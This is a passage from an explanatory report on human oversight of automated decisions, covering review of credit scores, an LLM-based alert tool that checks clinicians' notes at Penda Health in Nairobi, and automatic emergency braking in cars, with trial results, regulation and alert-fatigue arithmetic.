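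Each of these systems depends at some point on a person who can really change the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) cites an earlier warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and isn't just a formality. Four things largely determine whether the second lender's employee can provide such oversight.

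The employee needs authority to disagree with the score, and a formal power to override it isn't enough if using it puts the employee at risk. An employee who approves a low scorer may have to answer for the loan if the customer defaults, but nobody will ask about a refused customer who would have repaid, so the safest course is to follow every low score. The EDPS gives a starker example from the UK in 2020, when an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

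Time sets another limit. With 120 applications in an eight-hour day, an employee has four minutes for each, including the time to open the documents. That may be enough for a simple case but not for a disputed debt. Managers can measure this, although a long interval on the screen doesn't prove that anyone was reading. (Logs of people approving coding agents' requests have the same weakness.)

The employee also needs information from sources other than the score. The EDPS recommends showing the system's confidence level and the reasons for its result, which helps but doesn't show whether the data are correct. Payslips, bank statements and the applicant's explanation can reveal that an unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

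A competent employee understands both lending and the model. Employees who think the model is more reliable than they are may not challenge it when they have good reason to. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool, and people worried that its output was in effect determining those decisions.

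The EDPS therefore recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, which means the organisation should supervise the system as if it were acting alone. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation, but it suits the second lender well. The lender would have to check its refusals for patterns of error rather than rely on its employee to notice them.

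### Stopping, choosing and taking part

A reviewer with plenty of time and authority can still have very little to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer's part mathematically, treating the machine as a program that sometimes pauses for a person's input. A pause counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which results are still possible. The option to stop the program doesn't count as one.

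| Set-up | Real queries | What a loan officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the computer's answer through or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Choose between a refusal, a loan and a smaller loan |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Correct a debt, ask for a payslip, have the score recalculated, then change the terms |

In trivial monitoring, the machine's calculation doesn't depend on the person. In computability theory, such a machine computes a "total function", giving an answer for every input without outside help. Endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one reduction", in which the program makes one query and returns the answer as its result. Involved interaction corresponds to a "Turing reduction", in which the program can make repeated queries and use each answer in later steps.

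A monitor who can only stop decisions can protect the bank from a bad approval but can do almost nothing for an applicant who was wrongly refused, because stopping the refusal still leaves the applicant without a loan. For the right to contest a decision to be useful, the reviewer must be able to replace the refusal with an approval.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics does not account for how people think. Answering twenty fixed yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to making a single choice from a list of about a million combinations (2^20). A person can answer the questions in a few minutes but could not read the whole list. It is also hard to prove that a query is real, since a program can collect answers and ignore them.

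Chiodo and colleagues argue that more real queries offer the greatest potential for safety and make the machine's reasoning easier to follow. That is plausible for a disputed loan, but they support it with theory rather than a trial. They also warn that the more often person and machine pass the work back and forth, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result.

### Can oversight rules protect bad tools?

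For his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, surveyed 41 such policies from various countries. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the supervising these policies expect of them, and that the policies make things worse because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt inaccurate or unfair tools. He also argues that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker rather than on the officials who chose the tool or the company that sold it.

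Chiodo and colleagues share the concern about blame. They cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure and so allows the faulty machine to stay in use.

A bank could have the same problem. Suppose credit scores are unfairly low for people who have recently moved house. Each employee sees a few such applicants a week, all with other weaknesses in their files, and has no reason to suspect a pattern. If a journalist later discovers the pattern, the bank can truthfully say that an employee reviewed every refusal, but those reviews wouldn't have helped anyone, because the mistake was visible only across thousands of cases.

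Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

One reply is that oversight fails mainly when organisations design it badly. The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis and accepts that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm, but believes that clear roles, training and better interfaces can make oversight work. Chiodo and colleagues' distinction supports this to some extent, since we can infer little about people who can correct the data from the failures of people who can only stop the system. Staff at the child-welfare hotline, who could open the original records, also caught some of the faulty scores.

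Another objection to Green's remedy is that it is slow, and delay does harm if the existing human decisions are poor. The remedy also suits governments better than banks, because banks have no voters to approve their software. A financial regulator could take on part of that role.

Green is right that a lender should have to prove its oversight works. Good oversight may be possible, but that doesn't show that a particular lender has it, and the lender has the data to find out. Lenders still need to review individual cases as well as run the statistical audits he proposes. An audit would reveal unfair treatment of people who have moved house, but might never reveal that a single applicant has someone else's debt on her file.

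### What the screen and the records need

The legal rules exclude some common screen layouts but don't prescribe one. A page with a score, a red "refuse" label and a "confirm" button gives the employee no way to notice or correct a wrong entry. A better page would show the data behind the score with their sources, and let the employee correct an entry, request a new score and approve the loan. It would also show which changes would have altered the result, so the employee could tell the applicant.

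Disagreeing with the score shouldn't take more work than agreeing with it, as it does with Allegheny's mandatory flag, so the lender could ask employees for a short reason in both cases. It could also have them enter a provisional decision before they see the score, which would be an easy way to record how often the score changes their minds.

The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, so good records matter as much as the screen. For each application, the lender should keep the score, the model version, the data used, the times when the employee opened the file and decided, the decision and the reason for it. The AI Act requires lenders to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. After the German ruling of October 2026, a reason written at the time of the decision may be the best evidence that something other than the score led to a refusal,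 and it will be much more convincing than one written after a complaint arrives.

Keeping more records also means holding more personal data, which the GDPR requires organisations to limit and not to keep longer than necessary. A lender can partly address this by deleting individual files on schedule and keeping only totals, such as its monthly refusal rate for applicants with low scores.

The bureau also needs that total, because its legal position depends on how lenders use its scores, which it can't observe. Its contracts should require lenders to report the refusal rate for low scorers. A bureau that knows a lender refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers would struggle to argue that it only supplies information.

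## A language model that checks clinicians in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians examine patients and make their own decisions while a language model tool called AI Consult checks their notes in the background. It interrupts only if something looks seriously wrong, whereas a bank employee who reviews loan applications usually sees a score on every one. AI Consult can't change a diagnosis or stop a prescription, so it is an advisory failsafe, unlike emergency braking in cars, which acts on its own.

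The clinics are open day and night and handle over 1,000 visits a day, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. An officer may treat a feverish baby and a man with high blood pressure within an hour, often with no senior colleague to ask.

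### From reminders to a button

Penda's first tool, introduced in 2019, used decision trees rather than AI to remind clinicians, within the electronic medical record, what the guidelines recommended for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The rules were too narrow for the variety of patients, and history-taking and diagnosis remained weak.

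The first version of AI Consult followed in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button, chose the kind of feedback they wanted, and received a written answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues put use at about 60%.

Clinicians mostly skipped the button when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch mistakes, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help. Tutor CoPilot's button has the same limitation, but the result there is usually just a clumsy message to a pupil.

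Penda's staff reviewed 100 of the first version's answers and found none unsafe. An outside panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits and judged 7.8% of the answers potentially harmful, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. If the same rate applied to the answers Penda reviewed, a sample of 100 would contain no potentially harmful answers only about once in 3,000 tries, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. One member of the panel raised ten of its 37 "major" concerns.

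The panel also found that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that the model had mostly failed to object to a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan, so the gap may not reflect a preference for bad advice.

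### Choosing the moment to interrupt

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the plan unchanged.

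OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the missing diagnosis, and the clinician added it.

The check was difficult to time. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and would have had to take it back in front of the patient. A check that runs too early flags missing information that the clinician hasn't typed yet. Penda decided to run the check when the clinician clicks out of one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.

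This rule caused a fault during testing. A red alert about the previous field could arrive while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes. The clinician had to acknowledge the alert to continue, and the software counted that click as leaving the notes. It then sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could find them incomplete and return another red alert, restarting the cycle when the clinician acknowledged it. Penda's engineers fixed the fault by making the software ignore clicks on earlier alerts.

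The tool's alerts help only if they arrive while the clinician can still act on them. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, responses slowed so much that Penda had to rework the code, which brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, which left no time to act on an alert, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

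### Deciding what counts as red

In older warning systems, the threshold is often a number that someone can raise or lower. AI Consult's threshold is set mostly in the prompt, which defines each colour and gives examples. Penda used these examples to make missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician can't properly choose tests or a diagnosis without them.

Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were harder to deal with. They were medically reasonable, but so frequent that clinicians would have had to change how they worked, so Penda made the threshold for them more lenient. Penda also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

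The other colours solved problems with the display. At first the tool had only red pop-ups, which left no good way to show a moderate concern. It also showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. With the green tick, they knew they could move on.

Red alerts were still common for a failsafe. At the start of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool got a red alert in 45% of visits on its first check of at least one part of their notes. Some clinicians complained of false alarms, such as a red alert about injected medicine when they had already recorded that the patient couldn't keep tablets down.

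### Fewer errors in the notes

Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits, according to Korom and colleagues. (Their two groups add up to only 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives 20,859 visits in the AI group where the paper has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

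A panel of 108 physicians then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult during the month when clinicians were getting used to it and during the main study period.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Choice of tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
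| Diagnosis | 6% lower (not significant) | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower (not significant) | 13% lower |

The improvement in diagnosis and treatment came after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians with the tool how their rates compared with their peers'. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed near 40%. The main results therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching campaign.

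Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned what to write to avoid red alerts. Their notes did get longer, reaching about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 in the other group.

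The physicians on the panel saw only the notes, so they couldn't fully separate better care from better writing. They also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, treatment errors fell by 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction might be because clinicians had been writing for a similar model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

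The study also showed how important it is that clinicians see the alerts. In each group, one patient died in a case where Penda's reviewers thought the model's warnings might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the shadow-mode group and couldn't see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. But this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

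### A trial that measured patients' health

The randomised trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

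The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing who had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.08, where a value below 1 favours the tool. But the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

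The trial's paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The clinic at Zimmerman supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them, the group with more of those patients would look worse, even if the tool helped.

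| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

In this example, the tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because most of the patients whose clinicians used it came from the clinic with sicker patients. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics were in the tool's favour, though each was very uncertain.

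The adjusted result is therefore the better guide. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it doesn't show that the tool works. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A trial of this size would probably miss a reduction of about a quarter, though that would be well worth having when the model costs an average of four US cents per patient to run.

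### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

A panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the visits. When clinicians had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Even so, patients' health changed little.

Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician writes, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If 98% of patients avoid treatment failure without the tool, even a perfect tool could help only the other 2%. Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients.

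Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but the patient will probably feel much the same after two weeks. An unnecessary antibiotic may do no visible harm to the person who takes it. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (8% against 12%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

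The comparison may also have been too weak. All 16 clinics had access to the first version of AI Consult in 2024, so clinicians in the control group may already have learned from it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the first study suggests that clinicians ignore many alerts without encouragement.

The notes may have improved more than the care did. The Kenyan panels couldn't test this because they never met the patients.

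### A second look at the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Kano, Nigeria, in which 21 community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker drafted a plan, read a language model's comments on it and then revised it if they wanted to. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without being told which was which.

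The model commented on every plan, so it was decision support rather than a failsafe. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians saw little improvement. For the patients whose plans they rated in random order, they found at least one error in 64% of the first drafts and 63% of the revised plans. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but added useless tests. For example, the workers added 27 anaemia tests after reading the comments, only one of which was positive.

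Three academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 of the patients and found errors in 63% of the first drafts and 48% of the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement.

It isn't clear who was right. Many of the disagreements were about patients with high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks. The physicians at the clinic may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the extra medicine. Either way, the study is a good reason not to treat ratings of notes as a measure of patients' health, even for the most encouraging results from Nairobi.

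The workers did little to separate the model's good advice from its bad advice. The model made almost four recommendations per patient. The workers followed 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. In one case, the model advised checking that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

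Part of the problem was missing information. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. AI Consult also depends on what the clinician writes down. In three of the 12 safety reports during the first Nairobi study, it couldn't have helped because the record lacked the necessary details or the patient left early.

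### What an alert is worth

A failsafe with fixed accuracy can be very useful in one clinic and a nuisance in another, depending on how often clinicians make mistakes. Let e be the share of cases with an error, s the tool's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, eN contain an error and the tool flags s of those, which gives seN correct alerts. The other (1 − e)N cases are sound, and the tool wrongly flags f(1 − e)N of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

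PPV = se / (se + f(1 − e)).

Suppose a tool catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases.

| Share of cases with an error | Correct alerts per 1,000 cases | False alerts per 1,000 cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

If only 1% of cases contained an error, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% to get back to 47%. A safety net for reading mammograms has to work under roughly these conditions, because few of the women screened have cancer.

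The value of an alert also depends on what the clinician does with it. Let a be the share of correct alerts that clinicians act on, B the benefit of fixing an error, and C the average cost of an interruption. The average alert is then worth

PPV × a × B − C.

Suppose an interruption takes one minute, fixing an error is worth 20 minutes of a clinician's time, and clinicians act on half of the correct alerts. With a PPV of 47%, the average alert is worth a net 3.7 minutes. With a PPV of 7.5%, it loses a quarter of a minute, so the clinic would be better off without the tool. The break-even point is a PPV of 10%. If clinicians tire of false alarms and act on only a fifth of the correct alerts, the break-even point rises to 25%, so alert fatigue can make a tool worthless even if the model hasn't changed.

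Hospitals had this problem long before language models. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. A high override rate may mean that the alerts are poor. If only 7.5% of alerts are correct, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 92.5% of them. But alert fatigue can also lead doctors to dismiss good alerts.

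### How good were the red alerts?

During the randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. It rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

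Clinicians thus ignored far fewer alerts than doctors typically do with older hospital software. The formula suggests one reason is that errors are common at Penda. The first study's results imply that, in visits without the tool, physicians found a diagnostic error about a third of the time and a treatment error more than half the time, so even a fairly crude alarm would often be right.

The 92% isn't a PPV, because advice such as recording a patient's temperature again can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician has made no mistake. Korom and colleagues came closer to measuring PPV in the first study, where they compared the model's final colour for each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings.

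| Final colour | Diagnosis rated as an error | Treatment rated as an error | Choice of tests rated as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red really did mean a higher risk. For tests, the colour carried almost no information, so Penda could reasonably make those alerts less intrusive until the model gets better at them. (These are final colours, so they leave out alerts that clinicians had already resolved.)

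The green row is more worrying because physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the model flagged no concerns about treatment. Penda added the tick so that clinicians wouldn't waste time waiting, but a tired clinician could easily read it as approval of the plan. That would be automation bias, and it could cancel some of the benefit of the red alerts. Neither Nairobi study measured whether clinicians checked their own work less carefully after seeing the tick.

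If clinicians learn from the alerts and make fewer mistakes, e falls, and a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false. A threshold that worked well in the first month may therefore be too sensitive a year later, especially for the best clinicians. Penda could track this by asking physicians to review a random sample of visits every few months, as long as the sample includes plenty of green ones.

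## Emergency braking in cars

A driver about to hit a stopped car may have less than two seconds to react, while a clinician in Nairobi who gets a red alert has time to read it and ask the patient another question. Automatic emergency braking therefore warns the driver and, if the driver doesn't react, brakes the car, which makes it an acting failsafe.

### From camera to brake

A camera, a radar or both scan the road ahead. Software picks out vehicles and pedestrians, works out which of them are in the car's path, and estimates how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing. From these it calculates the time to collision (TTC), which is how long the car would take to hit the object if neither changed speed:

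TTC = distance / closing speed.

As the time to collision (TTC) falls, the system responds more strongly. First the driver hears a tone and sees a warning light. If nothing changes, many systems brake gently, which slows the car slightly and gives the driver a warning they can feel. Full braking comes last. If the driver is already braking but too weakly, the system adds force. In most cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator hard.

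Mistakes in the first step affect every later step. According to *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets*, a stationary car at the side of the road is particularly hard to handle because the software can't reliably tell it from harmless roadside objects. A system sensitive enough to detect every such car would also brake for some of those objects.

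### Why a warning can come too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 30 metres away, so the TTC is two seconds. A warning sounds, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time the car covers 22.5 metres, which leaves 7.5. At a speed v and a braking deceleration a, a car needs

stopping distance = v² / 2a.

Under hard braking of 8 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 225/16, or about 14 metres, to stop. A driver who responds correctly to the warning still hits the vehicle at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

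The braking system has almost no reaction time, so it can start braking as late as when the gap is about 14 metres and still stop. The driver would need the warning at about 37 metres.

| Speed | Gap a driver needs at the warning | Gap the system needs | TTC when the system must brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 21 m | 6 m | 0.6 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 37 m | 14 m | 0.9 s |
| 22 m/s (about 80 km/h) | 63 m | 30 m | 1.4 s |

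An earlier warning, at 37 metres, would solve the problem for this driver. But many drivers at that distance have already seen the stopped vehicle and are about to brake, so warning all of them could cause alert fatigue.

### What waiting gains and what it costs

The car takes about a second to get from 30 metres to 14. During that second the driver may brake or change lanes, or the vehicle ahead may drive off. Suppose 1,000 drivers reach the 30-metre point without braking, and 980 of them deal with the danger in the next second. A system that brakes at 30 metres interrupts all 1,000 drivers to help the remaining 20. Waiting until 14 metres raises the chance that braking is necessary from 2% to 100%, because the system then brakes only for those 20.

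Waiting also uses up the margin for error. If the system brakes 0.15 seconds late, the car is 2.25 metres too close and hits the vehicle at 6 m/s (22 km/h). A difference of that size is realistic, since carmakers have pointed to government tests of three vehicles in which the TTC at braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², stopping takes 22.5 metres, and a car that starts braking 14 metres away hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s.

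A crash at 6 m/s is a much better outcome than one at 15 m/s. Crash energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so the slower crash has 16% of the energy. Designers can make the car start braking earlier to allow for errors, but with each extra metre, it will also brake for a few more drivers who would have avoided the crash themselves.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE, an independent non-profit, does the analysis. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023, with police crash reports from 16 states.

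The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. They then compared cars with and without emergency braking:

reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with braking) / (striking / struck, without braking).

For example, if cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%. The full analysis also adjusts for things like the driver's age, alcohol, the weather and the speed limit.

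| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The effect on the worst crashes may be smaller because many of them involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone. The systems are improving. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which used the same data, found that the reduction in all rear-end crashes rose from 46% for the oldest cars to 52% for the newest.

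Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists was much less effective, reducing crashes that injured them by 8.5%. Darkness may be part of the reason, since about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

An earlier PARTS study of 47 million vehicles allows a comparison between failsafes that only warn the driver and those that also brake. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, reports that cars with only a collision warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, while cars with both had 49% fewer. The features were not assigned at random, and the cars with only a warning may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that such differences probably don't explain all of it.

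Lane-keeping systems show a weaker version of the same pattern. In the 2025 injury study, a warning alone did not significantly change how often cars ran off the road, while a warning plus automatic steering reduced these crashes by about 5%. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a system was on at the time of a crash.

### Braking for nothing

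Drivers call it phantom braking when the car brakes hard for a shadow, a bridge or nothing they can see. Even a tiny error rate causes many false activations across a large number of cars. Suppose a car comes up behind or passes 100 other vehicles a day, and the system brakes wrongly for one in 100,000. Its driver will have a false activation about once every three years, but a million such cars will have a thousand a day.

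False activations have led to several recalls. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the US because their software could detect an obstacle that wasn't there. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false warnings and sudden braking. NHTSA has also investigated complaints about other Teslas, Nissan's Rogue and two Honda models, and in 2024 it extended the Honda investigation to about three million vehicles. Complaints show that false activations happen but are a poor guide to how common they are, because many drivers never report one and some may complain about braking that was justified.

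The crash studies can't show how many people phantom braking has injured. A car that brakes for no reason is likely to get hit from behind, and PARTS uses crashes of that kind to estimate how much a car is on the road. If phantom braking caused many of them, the analysis would miss the harm and overstate the benefit of emergency braking. The distortion seems small. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a separate PARTS study used actual mileage and found a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, close to the 48% from the usual method. That is good evidence that emergency braking reduces these crashes.

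### The American rule and its critics

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to put emergency braking in nearly all their new American vehicles. They have now done so, according to the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the standard they agreed to was low. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a car passed if the system cut its speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both.

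NHTSA adopted *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule known as FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and originally gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Warnings and automatic braking must work at speeds of about 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark.

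In two tests for false activation, the car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars, and the system must not brake hard. The car must also detect malfunctions and alert the driver to them. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and cost $354 million a year, mostly for software.

Carmakers objected most strongly to the ban on any contact. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that one had failed some runs of the hardest test. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs.

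NHTSA (2024) refused in a second notice under the same title. It replied that the successful vehicle cost less than average and that its maker hadn't designed it to meet the rule. Other cars were also improving quickly. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

The carmakers have a point about repeated runs, though. A car that avoids contact in 98% of runs would complete 30 runs without contact only about 55% of the time. To pass reliably, it needs a wide safety margin, and the easiest way to get one is to brake earlier.

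Earlier braking causes more trouble at high speed. At 80 km/h the system must brake at least 1.4 seconds before impact, when a driver still has time to change lanes. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves two metres in one second, whatever its forward speed. So the system may have to brake for a driver who is about to pull out and overtake. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the Alliance's president as saying that the rule will "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and such cases give that claim some support. But NHTSA doesn't prescribe when a car must brake, so a carmaker can also gain margin from better sensors and stronger brakes.

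The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts it. NHTSA now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", citing early tests in which 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in poor light. It has also asked for data on false braking and its risks.

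Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". By NHTSA's 2024 estimate, two years without the rule could result in more than 700 additional deaths. The real figure would be lower because many cars will meet the standard early, and nobody has subtracted the harm that any extra phantom braking would cause.

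### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Aircraft are a useful test case for when a machine should take over, because the same kind of intervention has saved some crews and killed others.

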